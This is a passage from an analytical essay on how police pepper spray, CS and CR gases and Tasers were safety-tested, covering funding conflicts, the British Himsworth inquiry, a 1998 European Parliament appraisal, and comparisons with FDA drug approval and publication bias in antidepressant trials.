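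The death of Juan Correa Jr. in a Los Angeles jail in 2017 fits this description closely. Deputies sprayed Correa and a cellmate through the bars to stop a fight. Correa said he felt unwell, and collapsed in the shower about 48 minutes after the spraying. The medical examiner did not record the strength of the spray or the length of the exposure, and attributed the death to an enlarged heart and obesity. When the district attorney investigated, the examiner said that OC had no known mechanism for causing death, and that if it had killed Correa, it would have done so at once. Petty had described a mechanism, the narrowing of diseased airways, more than a decade earlier. The man from the restaurant queue had not died at once either, but had survived long enough to reach the police station. Correa may well have died of heart disease, but the examiner's reasons for excluding the spray were poor,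 and the district attorney relied on them in deciding that the deputies were not responsible.

Their other main case supports only part of the argument. Tyrone West died in Baltimore in 2013 after police sprayed, beat and restrained him. The state's examiner pointed to dehydration, the heat and abnormalities in West's heart, and did not mention OC as a factor. The family engaged two outside experts, who disagreed but blamed positional asphyxia. The experts' opinion suggests that the state's examiner was too ready to find a natural cause, but it is not evidence that the spray killed West.

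Some examiners did not assume that the spray was harmless. The autopsy report on Robinson named it, as did the pathologists in Petty's two airway cases. Petty, who in 1994 had helped to clear the spray in all 30 deaths, later accepted that it could kill people with asthma. He could have defended his first verdict by blaming asthma alone.

Keel and Walters also overstate how poisonous the spray is. They cite a 1995 toxicology review that Sandia National Laboratories prepared for the National Institute of Justice, and calculate from it that 1.46 fluid ounces of OC, absorbed through the skin, would kill half of all 180-pound people. They call this a small to modest amount. But the figure is for pure extract, and police sprays are mostly solvent. A 70-gram canister with 5 per cent OC holds 3.5 grams of it, so a person would have to absorb all the OC in about twelve canisters to reach the dose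 they calculated.

Their criticism of the Sandia review's reasoning is better founded. The reviewer had few toxicology studies of OC products to rely on and gave no lethal concentration for inhaled OC, but was reassured by OC's long use in food and skin creams. The FBI's chemists had reasoned the same way, though no seller is known to have paid Sandia.

### The Taser and its maker's money

Much more is public about who funded research on the Taser, a weapon that uses electric pulses to make muscles contract involuntarily. The manufacturer, TASER International, paid for a good deal of safety research, and many researchers disclosed their ties to it in print. Cardiologists at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), could therefore sort the studies by funding, which nobody could have done with Ward's undisclosed payments.

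For *Funding source and author affiliation in TASER research* (2011), Azadani, Tseng and colleagues searched a medical database and found 50 experiments and field studies of the Taser on people or animals. They excluded reviews, editorials and single-case reports. Two reviewers who did not know the hypothesis graded each study's conclusion. The team counted a study as linked to the Taser's manufacturer if the company had paid for any of it or if any author had disclosed a financial tie.

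| Conclusion about the Taser | Linked to the company | Not linked |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0 | 7 |
| Probably harmful | 1 | 5 |
| Unlikely to be harmful | 6 | 8 |
| Not harmful | 16 | 7 |
| Total | 23 | 27 |

If the two lower grades count as a finding of safety, 22 of the 23 linked studies made that finding, compared with 15 of the 27 others. (The article's abstract mistakenly gives the number of unlinked studies as 22.) The odds of a safety finding are the number of studies that made one divided by the number that did not, which is 22/1 = 22 for the linked studies and 15/12 = 1.25 for the others. The odds ratio is therefore 22/1.25 = 17.6.

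Linked studies found the Taser safe 96 per cent of the time and the others 56 per cent, so linked studies did so 1.7 times as often. The article concludes that they were 18 times as likely to do so, which misreads an odds ratio of 17.6 as a ratio of probabilities. The odds ratio also depends heavily on one paper, and would have been 8.4 if a second linked study had found probable harm. Its confidence interval, from 2.1 to 150, reflects this uncertainty.

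Even that interval may be too narrow, because the calculation treats the 50 studies as independent. One researcher, J. D. Ho, was an author of 16 of them, including all four that the article cites as examples of company-linked work. On the other side, a few research groups produced several of the pig experiments. The table may therefore reflect the habits of a handful of teams as much as the effect of money.

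Azadani and colleagues offered several explanations besides researcher bias. Some company-funded teams shocked healthy volunteers in the back, far from the heart, while some independent teams shocked anaesthetised pigs close to the heart. Pigs' hearts also fall into dangerous rhythms more easily than human ones. Both groups could have reported their results honestly and still disagreed, because they had asked different questions. The company may also have left unfavourable results unpublished. Researchers without company money could have had interests of their own, such as fees for testifying against the manufacturer, which Azadani's team could not reliably trace.

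Some of these explanations would not clear the company, which could have misled the public through its choice of experiments or by withholding bad results. A duty to publish would reveal the withheld results, but it would not require anyone to run tests with the darts closer to the heart.

The cardiologists were not complete outsiders either. Their senior author, Byron Lee, had co-written one of the 50 studies, which linked the adoption of Tasers to an increase in sudden deaths in custody. In a later article on the HMP Global Learning Network, the group noted that the death rate returned to its earlier level after the first full year of use. The team also toned down its title. A conference version, by Azadani, Tseng and Marcus (2011), was titled *Funding Source and Author Affiliation Severely Biases TASER Research*. The full title of the journal article replaced "severely biases" with "strongly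 associated", and the data support no stronger claim.

The argument about the Taser continued in medical journals, where *TASER Electronic Control Devices and Cardiac Arrests*, by Kroll, Lakkireddy and Stone, formed one half of a two-part debate on whether the device can cause cardiac arrest. Kroll had co-written, with Ho, one of the four papers cited as company-linked. Readers are entitled to know that, but it does not settle whether the Taser causes cardiac arrests or they occur by coincidence.

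### An unreliable test and a false result

Ward's conflict of interest made the FBI's verdict unreliable but not necessarily wrong. The FBI was largely right that the spray disables most people, which the Baltimore County arrests support, and that healthy people usually recover quickly, which is consistent with the San Diego experiment. Its reassurance about serious harm was too broad, given the injuries in the poison-centre records and the two deaths of people with diseased airways. The later studies have not settled whether the spray seriously harms drugged or exhausted people in restraints, whom the FBI never tested.

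An honest unit running the same tests would also have missed these dangers. Someone who rejects the FBI's research because of the payments is left as uncertain about the spray as the unit was when it started in 1987, with no new reason to think it deadly. That uncertainty could still be reason enough for a police force to delay buying it.

In 1995 no federal agency could require safety studies of pepper spray. The IACP reported that no federal agency regulated the spray, and that many police officials and people in the industry wanted a regulator so that someone could examine standards and safety more fully. It added that until researchers carried out clinical studies, information would come "solely from experience in the field".

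## The demand to treat riot chemicals like drugs and publish the tests first

Britain considered who should check police irritants a quarter of a century before American police officials asked for a regulator. A British government inquiry proposed that the authorities judge such chemicals more like drugs than weapons and publish the research on them. The 1998 study for the European Parliament adopted both ideas and made them stricter.

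### Londonderry and the Himsworth inquiry

Late on 12 August 1969, police in Londonderry fired CS at rioters in the Bogside, a poor Catholic district. It was the first time anyone had used the gas on civilians in the United Kingdom. In about a day and a half, the police used 1,091 cartridges and 14 grenades, which together held about 14 kilograms of CS, according to Feigenbaum's *The Science of Making CS Gas “Safe”*, an extract from a history of tear gas. The Bogside lies low, so the gas hung there for hours, and some cartridges went through the windows of flats. A year earlier, a minister had told Parliament that the police would never use such weapons to control disturbances, as Dixon (1971) pointed out in *Use of CS gas*, a Spectator column.

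The Home Secretary asked Sir Harold Himsworth, a physician and former secretary of the Medical Research Council, to find out whether the gas had harmed people. In a letter of 8 December to Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, Himsworth (1969) wrote that he had agreed to serve after receiving assurances that the inquiry would be independent, that its report would be published, and that the committee could keep what it learned within "professional discretion".

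The letter also reports a conclusion of the committee that later campaigners took up: if civil authorities were to have CS, they should judge its effects from a point of view "more akin to that from which we regard a drug". The Home Secretary accepted this, and a larger committee began a full study of the gas's toxicology. Feigenbaum presents the comparison with drugs as a Home Office guideline, useful for keeping CS out of the debate at the time about chemical weapons in war. Himsworth's letter, written within months of the events, is better evidence that the committee proposed the comparison. But the government did benefit in February 1970, when the Foreign Secretary drew on the committee's interim report to announce that CS fell outside the Geneva Protocol, the treaty against chemical warfare.

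To judge CS as a drug, the committee had to ask how far the dose that works lies below the dose that injures, and whether the side effects outweigh the benefit. Neither question fits a riot very well, because police can't measure out CS as a doctor measures a patient's dose. The amount each person receives depends on the wind and the buildings, and the benefit goes mostly to people other than those exposed. The committee recognised that the gas would reach children, pregnant women, the old and the sick as well as healthy rioters. Under the drug comparison it had to consider them, but it could not use that comparison to decide how much harm to bystanders was acceptable to end a riot.

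The committee was only partly independent. None of its eight members had worked at Porton Down, the Ministry of Defence's chemical research station, but one chaired the Chemical Defence Advisory Board, according to an answer in Hansard (1970), the official record of Parliament. The committee could reach its own verdict, but much of its evidence came from experiments at Porton, which had been developing CS for riot control since the 1950s.

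Meanwhile the army and police went on using CS. In November 1970 the MP Bernadette Devlin, who had helped organise the Bogside's defence, asked the defence minister Ian Gilmour to stop the armed forces using it until the committee had reported. Gilmour replied only "No" (Hansard, 1970). In her questions, Devlin referred to 43 sets of disturbances in Northern Ireland in which the security forces had already used the gas.

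### The publication rule

The committee's final findings, the Home Office's *Report of the enquiry into the medical and toxicological aspects of CS* (1971), appeared that September, about a year later than the government had promised. The committee cleared CS for use in civil disturbances, with a warning about enclosed spaces. Dixon was not reassured. The experiments on people had used fit young servicemen in controlled conditions, much like the FBI's later pepper-spray tests on volunteers, and Dixon asked what would happen to old people who could not get away when several canisters landed in their doorway. Yet Dixon called the committee's recommendation on publishing research an "outstanding public service", and reported that the government had accepted it.

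Accounts differ on when the committee wanted the research published. *Health and Safety in Policing*, a study of British CS sprays by the sociologist Rappert, quotes the committee's report as saying that the research relevant to the decision "should straight away be published in the appropriate scientific journals". Dixon took this to apply when the government releases a chemical for civil use. But *An Appraisal of Technologies of Political Control*, Wright's 1998 study for the European Parliament, describes a duty to publish the safety tests in full "prior to any authorization".

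Wright's rule is much stronger than the wording Rappert quotes, because it would make a government wait until the papers were published before approving a chemical. The quoted wording would let a government approve the chemical first and then send the papers to a journal. Both the quotation and Dixon's account, written within weeks of the report, support the weaker reading, so the demand to publish first seems to be partly Wright's own.

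The committee did not apply even the weaker version to its own evidence. While preparing its final report, it received Porton experiments that showed more severe effects of CS. Feigenbaum found that the members agreed to delay journal publication of these experiments until three to six months after the report, because "hostile parties" could use them to confuse the public. Gilmour had told Parliament that the committee was free to publish everything about CS that the ministry had given it, so the delay was apparently the committee's choice. Newspapers and MPs therefore discussed the report's conclusions without some of the least favourable evidence.

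### CR in 1973

CR, a stronger irritant that causes temporary blindness, was the first test of the rule. One Porton report compared the sensation to being thrown blindfolded into a bed of stinging nettles. The government authorised CR in 1973 for use in special circumstances anywhere in the United Kingdom.

That December the MP Frank Allaun asked whether the published details met Himsworth's requirements. Gilmour replied that they did (Hansard, 1973). The British Medical Journal had published a note on CR in July, and *Medicine, Science and the Law* a report on its effects and treatment in October, and more papers would follow. Allaun objected that the committee had wanted immediate publication, and that several eminent professors had protested about a single brief paper in an obscure journal. On that view, the release was premature. Gilmour answered that ministers could not tell journals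 what to print or how quickly.

On the weaker reading of the rule, which requires only prompt publication after a weapon is authorised, Gilmour had a reasonable case, since two articles had appeared within the year. But the reply about journals shows why the timing matters. Under that reading, the police are free to use the weapon while a slow journal delays the scrutiny. If the government had to publish before authorising the weapon, a slow journal would delay its use as well.

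In 1977, critics challenged the Defence Secretary to withdraw CR until the government had complied with Himsworth's recommendations. According to Wright, the minister refused, said the government had already complied, and cited a string of articles. All but one were published after 1973, and none dealt with cancer, an obvious question about a chemical meant for people's skin.

None of this shows that CR was unusually dangerous. Wright wrote the appraisal for the Omega Foundation, a Manchester research group. The group's later study, *Crowd Control Technologies* (2000), cites research suggesting that CR is less toxic than CS and less likely to damage the eyes, but notes that nobody had studied CR in actual operations. The government may have chosen a relatively safe irritant, but outsiders could not have checked its safety in 1973.

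### CS spray in 1996

British police began asking for a personal spray in the early 1990s. In 1995 the Home Office chose a French product containing 5 per cent CS dissolved in methyl isobutyl ketone (MIBK), an industrial solvent. The French gendarmerie had carried it since the late 1980s, and the Home Office took this as evidence that it was safe, though the gendarmes had not systematically recorded its effects. American police chiefs had likewise taken the FBI's use of pepper spray as evidence of its safety.

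Rappert reconstructed how the Home Office had checked the spray. Before the trials, Porton Down gave an opinion on the likely toxicity of CS and MIBK together but did no formal research on the combination. The Department of Health looked up MIBK in standard reference books. Porton also reviewed the readily available information on CS, most of which concerned its use as an aerosol, although a liquid spray puts far more of the chemical on the skin and into the eyes. Initial tests in early 1995 ended after several officers suffered serious injuries.

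Operational trials began in March 1996 with about 4,000 officers in 16 forces. In July Porton completed a comparison of two solvents and strongly recommended that future trials use methylene chloride instead of MIBK. In August, a month before the trials were due to end, the Home Office approved the spray with MIBK. The Home Secretary, Michael Howard, said it presented "no serious risk to health". Newspapers later reported that the Department of Health had overruled Porton and that Howard had not known of the advice.

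Publishing first would have made a difference here. Porton, a government laboratory with nothing to sell, found a problem and reported it before the decision. Officials then set its advice aside, and nobody outside government could object. The solvent study reached the House of Commons Library only in 1997, after MPs asked for it. That year Porton reviewed the solvents again and ruled out MIBK on toxicological grounds. The Home Office later dismissed the review as a "theoretical" exercise.

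In 1998 a Home Office minister, Alun Michael, said that scientists had tested the spray about as thoroughly as they would have to test a "new pharmaceutical drug". The government's own toxicology advisers undermined this claim the following year. They reported that the available data did not, in general, raise concerns about the spray, but they could find no data on the acute toxicity of CS dissolved in MIBK, or on how much the mixture irritates skin. Scientists had studied CS itself for decades, but police were spraying people with the mixture, and a drug company would be unlikely to get approval for a medicine after testing only one of its ingredients. The advisers also recommended following up people whom police had sprayed, but no results had appeared by early 2002.

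Comparing the spray with a drug also means asking what happens after approval. The official review of the trials did not record how long symptoms lasted or whether any appeared later, although some officers injured in training had developed symptoms hours after exposure. The television programme *Dispatches* interviewed 34 people sprayed during the trials and reported that two-thirds still had blistered skin and trouble breathing three days later. The sample was small and chosen by journalists, but the interviews covered a question the official review had left out. Police trainees walked over ground treated with a weaker spray that contained methylene chloride, so even thousands of uneventful training sessions would have provided little evidence about the spray officers carried on duty.

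No one checked the canisters as a drug inspector would, either. The British specification already called for five times the CS concentration of comparable American sprays and five times the flow, so a British spray would release 25 times as much CS in the same time. The Omega Foundation reports that one police force tested its stock and found between 5.4 and 6.8 per cent CS instead of 5. Another force found 8.5 per cent, which would release CS at more than 42 times the American rate. A Home Office note recorded that the French manufacturer had not been measuring the concentration. Safety research on a 5 per cent spray, however thorough, would not have covered what was in those canisters.

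In July 1998 The Lancet called for police to stop using the spray until the government published the evidence for its safety. Much of the missing research never followed. Dimitroglou, Rachiotis and Hadjichristodoulou (2015), in *Exposure to the Riot Control Agent CS and Potential Health Effects*, found 35 studies from 1991 to 2014. Only three were analytical, and 25 were case reports, which can show that injuries happen but not how often. The reports included life-threatening and long-term effects, which the reviewers linked to exposure in enclosed spaces.

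### The appraisal for the European Parliament

Wright's appraisal is dated 6 January 1998, while the argument over CS spray continued. The European Parliament's technology assessment unit, Scientific and Technological Options Assessment (STOA), commissioned it from the Omega Foundation. Most of the text concerns surveillance, prisons, torture equipment and arms exports. The section on crowd control weapons also covers plastic bullets and new American devices such as sticky foam and acoustic weapons.

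The title page of Wright's text describes it as a working document, circulated for consultation. It was not an official publication of STOA or the European Parliament, and it did not necessarily represent the Parliament's view. Wright was recommending what a committee of the Parliament should ask for, so writers who cite the text as the Parliament's own demand overstate its authority.

Wright argued that if safety had really been the main reason for adopting these weapons, the research would have been especially thorough before anyone authorised them. British research on CS did not seem that thorough. The claim that CS did not harm people with breathing problems rested on a study of two rabbits with bronchitis, and researchers finished the cancer experiments two years after the gas came into intensive use in Northern Ireland. The most recent example was the FBI's approval of pepper spray,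 and Ward's payments. Wright therefore urged the Parliament to make Himsworth's principle the minimum standard for every chemical irritant in the European Union.

### What the recommendations would have required

Five of the recommendations at the end of the section concern the testing of weapons.

| Recommendation | What Wright asked for |
|---|---|
| (iii) | Objective criteria for the medical effects of "non-lethal" weapons, independent of existing commercial and government research |
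| (iv) | An independent report on new American weapons, and a ban on their use in Europe in the meantime |
| (v) | A ban on pepper spray in member states until new independent research is done |
| (vi) | Publication of research on chemical irritants in open journals before any authorisation, and safety criteria like those for drugs |
| (vii) | Public release of safety research on all crowd control weapons before any decision to deploy them |

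Meeting the demand for independent criteria would have required someone to decide in advance which injuries count, how to measure them and how many are too many. This would have kept manufacturers and police forces from choosing the criteria after seeing the results. But Wright did not say who would do the work or pay for it, and independence from all existing government research is hard to achieve. The appraisal condemned plastic bullets by a US Army standard, under which an impact above 90 foot-pounds causes severe damage. Two years later the Omega Foundation proposed a European limit of 122 joules, the same figure in metric units. The appraisal's warning about pepper spray also relied on Army scientists. Wright evidently accepted government research that showed danger, which makes some sense, since an army has little reason to exaggerate the harm done by weapons it may want to use. But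 a rule excluding such research would have removed some of his best evidence.

The interim ban on new weapons covered only devices that American companies made or licensed. It would have kept out sticky foam and acoustic guns but let British officers keep using the French-made CS spray. The country of manufacture is a poor indication of how well a weapon was tested.

Halting pepper spray would have been easier in Europe than in America, because few European forces had adopted it. The difficulty was deciding when to lift the ban. Wright asked for new independent research, and in the body of the text for its full publication and peer review, but did not say what the research had to show. Read literally, this condition would have allowed the ban to end even if the published research found serious harm. Wright also did not ask researchers to declare payments that they or their families received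 from manufacturers, the rule that would have applied most directly to Ward.

Drug-style safety criteria would have required the most work. At a minimum, researchers would have had to test the complete spray, including its solvent and propellant, at the doses police actually deliver, and consider asthma, heart disease and pregnancy. Someone would also have had to check the contents of canisters and collect reports of injuries after approval. No ethics committee would let researchers spray drugged, exhausted people in handcuffs, so they would have had to follow up real arrests carefully instead.

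Publishing research in a journal serves a different purpose from releasing it to the public. A journal's referees may catch mistakes, but review takes time, and editors may reject a dull study that finds no harm. The wider demand for public release covers every kind of crowd control weapon and does not depend on an editor. A ministry could meet it by putting a report in a public library the same day. Under that rule, Porton's advice on MIBK would have been available before the Home Office made its decision. Wright extended the rule to weapons already in use, but it was too late to publish before deploying those, so a government could at most release old files and reconsider.

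All of these demands required an authority that would wait for the research and could refuse approval. Wright's five recommendations did not create one. The European Parliament could call for a ban, but member states equipped their own police. In Britain, chief constables could decline a weapon the Home Office had approved, as those of Northamptonshire and Sussex did with CS spray.

### What Parliament and member states did

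Wright's findings reached the STOA panel in December 1997 and the Parliament's civil liberties committee in January 1998, and they attracted a lot of press attention. But by September, the related item on the full Parliament's agenda was about electronic eavesdropping, which the appraisal had also covered, rather than police sprays.

For that debate the group prepared a shorter version, the Omega Foundation's *An Appraisal of the Technologies of Political Control* (1998), which turned the recommendations into "policy options" that members "may wish to consider". It kept the demands to publish the tests first and to use drug criteria almost word for word, but replaced the interim ban on American weapons with a suggestion to consider restricting them. On pepper spray, it now asked for a halt until "independent non-FBI funded research" had evaluated the risks. This wording excluded the FBI,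 which had funded one discredited set of tests, but left open whether money from a manufacturer or another police agency would be acceptable.

In January 1999 the Parliament passed a resolution on a related subject, calling for an international convention to ban research and development of weapons that could manipulate people by acting on the brain. The resolution did not set up a testing regime for the irritants that European police already carried.

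The Omega Foundation's study of June 2000, another working document, still listed publication before authorisation and drug-style criteria as options. It also listed keeping the status quo, in which governments and companies often did the research after authorisation. The study found that in Europe the medical research needed to justify some crowd control weapons was absent or incomplete. It went beyond the appraisal by proposing an independent assessment of each new police technology and licences for manufacturers and suppliers, which a government could withdraw for poor quality control. These proposals would have supplied the power to refuse that had been missing. The group cited Zarc, the owner of Cap-Stun, as evidence that companies could afford openness, because Zarc had published its technical data and remained profitable.

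The same study weakened part of the case against pepper spray by reporting that the US Marines had rejected claims that the spray damages genes and nerves, although they had restricted field training with it for a time. The evidence on eyes was more troubling, and Sweden refused to adopt the spray partly because research had shown a risk of severe damage to the cornea.

In Britain, Home Office scientists said there was not enough information to allow the use of PAVA, a synthetic version of the pepper irritant. Sussex police, who had turned down CS spray, began trials of PAVA in April 2001 anyway, after it had passed numerous safety tests carried out on Porton's advice. Rappert found that the dispute was about what it means to regulate something "akin" to a drug. The Home Office was withholding approval from PAVA despite these tests, five years after it had approved CS spray, whose mixture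 of irritant and solvent had hardly been tested.

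## Drug approval: tests run by the maker, judged by a regulator

Himsworth's committee and Wright both wanted governments to judge police irritants much as they judge drugs. Wright also wanted research that was independent of existing commercial studies, but American drug approval relies on commercial studies. The company that hopes to sell a drug normally pays for the trials, runs them or hires people to run them, and sends the results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). FDA staff check the company's work, and the company may not sell the drug until they approve it.

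### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

The FDA describes the steps in two guides for patients. A sponsor, usually a drug company but sometimes a research institution, first tests a compound in the laboratory and on animals. Most compounds get no further. If the results are promising, the sponsor files an investigational new drug application with the animal results and a plan for human trials. The FDA decides whether the trials are reasonably safe to begin. A local review board of scientists and non-scientists must also approve the plan and check that the volunteers understand the risks and have consented.

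Human trials then usually run in three phases.

| Phase | Usual number of people | What the researchers want to know |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 80, mostly healthy volunteers | Which side effects are most frequent, and how the body processes the drug |
| 2 | A few dozen to about 300 patients | Whether the drug seems to work, and its short-term side effects |
| 3 | Several hundred to about 3,000 | Whether it works and is safe in different groups, at different doses and alongside other drugs |

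The FBI's pepper-spray experiments correspond roughly to phase 1, and the bureau never did anything like phase 3.

Even phase 3 trials miss rare harms. By the rule of thumb applied earlier to the FBI's volunteers, a drug that seriously injures none of 3,000 people could still seriously injure one in 1,000, or a thousand people if a million took it.

Once the sponsor thinks it has enough evidence, it files a new drug application with all the animal and human data, its own analyses and a description of how it makes the drug. The FDA has 60 days to decide whether the application is complete enough to review. A team that includes doctors, chemists and statisticians then looks for weaknesses in the studies and decides whether it agrees with the sponsor's conclusions. Inspectors visit the factory, and the sponsor must show that it will sell the same product it tested. Nobody enforced such a rule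 for British CS spray, and some canisters were far too strong.

The FDA aims to act on at least 90 per cent of standard applications within ten months, and on priority drugs within six. It either approves the drug or sends a "complete response letter" explaining why it will not approve the application as it stands. The sponsor can then do more studies, correct the fault, ask for a hearing or give up. Since every drug has side effects, "safe" here means that the benefits appear to outweigh the known risks. In difficult cases the FDA may consult a committee of outside experts. It usually follows their advice but does not have to.

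The FDA can approve a drug faster if it treats a serious illness that has no satisfactory treatment. For this accelerated approval, the sponsor can rely on a surrogate endpoint, a laboratory finding or other sign that probably predicts a benefit to patients. Gleevec, a leukaemia drug, won approval this way after three phase 2 studies showed that it reduced the number of cancerous cells in the blood and bone marrow. The sponsor has to continue its studies after approval, and the FDA can withdraw the drug if those studies do not confirm the early results.

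The FDA also collects reports of side effects for all approved drugs and can require further studies of them. Hilzenrath (2026), in *The FDA requires follow-up studies for drugs and devices*, reported that hundreds of these studies were behind schedule. RAPS's *Study*, a July 2026 news item from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society about an article in JAMA Network Open, reported that sponsors had finished the required work for nearly nine in ten drugs approved on condition of further study, and had published most of the results. Both reports can be accurate, because Hilzenrath counted late studies, of medical devices as well as drugs, while the journal article counted drugs whose studies were finished. A finished study may still have run years late, and patients would have taken the drug during that time without its results.

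### Checks on a company that tests its own drug

A company that runs its own trials has many chances to favour its product, and the FDA has several ways to limit them. One is to make the company commit itself before a trial starts by giving the FDA a protocol that states how it will collect and analyse the data and which result, the primary outcome, will count as success.

Suppose researchers compare a useless drug with a placebo on ten unrelated measures, each with a 5 per cent chance of wrongly favouring the drug. The chance that at least one measure does so is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. Researchers who may choose the primary outcome after seeing the results can report that measure as a success, whereas having to choose it beforehand keeps the chance of a false success at 5 per cent.

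The FDA also gets the raw data, and its statisticians redo the analyses. Inspectors visit some of the trial sites and compare the forms sent to the sponsor with the patients' medical records. According to an older FDA guide, the agency does 300 to 400 of these inspections a year, and about 3 per cent find violations serious enough for official action, such as falsified data.

Rules on investigators' finances are in Part 54 of Title 21, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Financial Disclosure by Clinical Investigators* (1998). The company has to list everyone who ran the studies on which its case mainly rests. For each investigator it does not employ, it must either certify that none of the following interests exists or disclose them:

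- pay that could be higher if the result is favourable
- a patent or other property interest in the product
- more than $50,000 of shares in the sponsor, or any stake whose value cannot be read from public prices
- other payments from the sponsor worth more than $25,000, such as consulting retainers or research grants, on top of the cost of the study

The rule also covers the investigator's spouse and dependent children. For shares and other payments, it applies during the study and for one year afterward.

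The FDA published this rule on 2 February 1998, four weeks after the date on Wright's appraisal. A similar rule for police weapons would probably have caught Ward. The payments to his wife's company in the year after the FBI's tests came to well over $25,000, and a regulator would presumably count them as payments to her. Ward could have lied, but the seller would have had to lie too, because one of its senior officials signs the certificate and the seller must keep payment records that the FDA can inspect.

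Part 54 does not ban any of these interests. The FDA weighs them against the design of the study, and worries less if there were many investigators or if they did not know which patients had received the drug. If it has serious doubts, it can audit the investigator's data, ask for an analysis of how much those data affected the overall result, request another independent study, or refuse to count the study. The company only has to identify investigators who are its own employees, since their interest in the outcome is obvious.

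All these checks depend on the regulator's power to refuse a drug. A company that withholds its protocol or data does not get approval. Porton Down, by contrast, could only advise the Home Office against the solvent in CS spray.

No step in this sequence requires the company to publish its trials before approval. American drug law therefore lacks Wright's rule about publishing first, though it requires much more evidence than he recommended. The FDA sees nearly all of that evidence, while the doctors who prescribe the drug rely mostly on medical journals.

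### The same trials in journals and in the FDA's files

The FDA keeps its own record of the trials, so researchers can measure what is missing from the journals. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) did this for 12 antidepressants that the FDA had approved between 1987 and 2004. Turner, a former FDA drug reviewer, and the rest of the team got some of the agency's reviews from its website and others from colleagues who had used freedom of information requests. The reviews covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients. The team then looked for a journal article on each trial, and wrote to the manufacturers when it could not find one.

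| FDA's verdict on the trial | Trials | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as positive despite the FDA's verdict | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| Total | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

Most of the "questionable" trials had missed their primary outcome but done well on several secondary ones. In the FDA's files, 38 of 74 trials (51 per cent) were positive. A doctor who read every article would have found 51 trials, of which 48 (the 37 and the 11), or 94 per cent, seemed positive.

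The 11 trials in the fourth column had all missed their primary outcome. Nine of the articles left that result out, and two placed it behind a more favorable one. Turner and colleagues could detect this because the FDA's reviews recorded what each company had promised to measure.

The drugs also looked stronger in the journals than they were. The team measured strength by Hedges' g, which is the difference between the average results on the drug and on the placebo, divided by the standard deviation of patients' scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. The effect was 0.31 in the FDA's data for all 74 trials but 0.41 in the journal articles, about 32 per cent higher. In the FDA's data for the published trials alone, it was 0.37. So roughly 0.06 of the exaggeration came from leaving trials out of the journals, and the other 0.04 from how the articles presented the trials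 that were published.

Each of the 12 drugs beat the placebo when the team combined all of that drug's trials, and one trial without a significant result does not prove that a drug fails. The count of unpublished trials is probably a little too high, because the team ignored articles that reported several trials together. The team also could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing results or journals had rejected them. Because companies sponsored all 74 trials, the comparison cannot show whether university researchers would have behaved better.

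The FDA knew about the failed trials when it approved the drugs. Its access to the data protected the approval decision, but not doctors' later decisions about whether to prescribe one of the drugs and which to choose.

Fourteen years later, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the comparison for four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA had judged 15 of their 30 trials positive, and journals had published all 15 as positive. Of the other 15 trials, journals published seven with their disappointing results intact and did not publish six. The remaining two appeared only in an article that combined them, did not use the planned method of analysis and highlighted a positive result.

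The share of unsuccessful trials that journals reported faithfully therefore rose from 11 per cent for the older drugs to 47 per cent for the newer ones. (The 11 per cent is 4 trials out of 37. The 2008 article has 3 out of 36, a difference too small to matter.) Journals reported 24 trials of the newer drugs, and 17 of these, or 71 per cent, appeared positive. That is still well above the 50 per cent of trials that the FDA judged positive.

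The exaggeration of the drugs' effect fell by half, from 0.10 to 0.05. But the newer drugs were also weaker in the FDA's data, with an average effect of 0.24, so the exaggeration fell only from about 32 to 21 per cent of the effect. It disappeared when the team counted only doses that the FDA had unambiguously approved, but this is a generous test because the FDA approves the doses that did best in the trials.

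The improvement was uneven. Journals reported every trial of the two newest drugs, levomilnacipran and vortioxetine, in line with the FDA's verdict. Vilazodone had seven trials, but journals published only the two that succeeded, so a doctor reading them would not have learned of the five failures.

### Company money and favourable results

The funding effect is the tendency of company-funded studies to favour the company's product. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues measured it for drugs and medical devices in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review for Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical evidence. They gathered 75 papers that each compared industry-sponsored studies with other studies.

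| What the review compared | Ratio, industry to other studies | 95% confidence interval | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on whether the product works favour it | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | Moderate |
| Overall conclusions favour it | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | Low |
| Results on harms favour it | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | Very low |

If 60 of every 100 studies without industry money found that a product worked, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 76 of every 100 industry-sponsored studies did. The corresponding ratio in the Taser review was larger, at 1.7, but it came from 50 studies by a few teams. Lundh's team had only four papers on harms, which matter most for a weapon, and the confidence interval is so wide that company money could make studies either more or less likely to report danger.

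Poor technique does not explain the gap. Industry-sponsored studies were no worse than others at assigning patients to treatments or following them up, and they were better at blinding (keeping patients and researchers from knowing who got which treatment). The cause must therefore be something the standard quality checks do not examine. For example, a company might test its drug against too low a dose of a rival's in an otherwise flawless trial. The write-up may also contribute, because the conclusions of industry-sponsored studies agreed with their own results less often than those of other studies did (ratio 0.83).

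Lundh and colleagues concluded that sponsorship "leads to" more favourable results, which is somewhat stronger than their comparison allows. Companies may pay for large trials only when early results are good, so part of the gap may reflect better drugs rather than bias. But this could not explain why the conclusions of sponsored studies fit their results less well.

*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 279 of 303 trials funded only by industry (92 per cent) and in 85 of 106 with mixed funding (80 per cent). Researchers may well cite successful trials more than failures, so both percentages are probably higher than for trials in general. Results favoured the sponsor in 90 per cent of the trials whose full protocol was public and 84 per cent of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance.

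### The duty to register and report

The FDA's record of trials was private, so it didn't help doctors decide how to treat patients. A public register, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000, but few companies used it at first. In 2004 a committee of leading medical editors announced that their journals would publish only trials that researchers had registered before starting. The next year, registrations rose by 73 per cent in five months.

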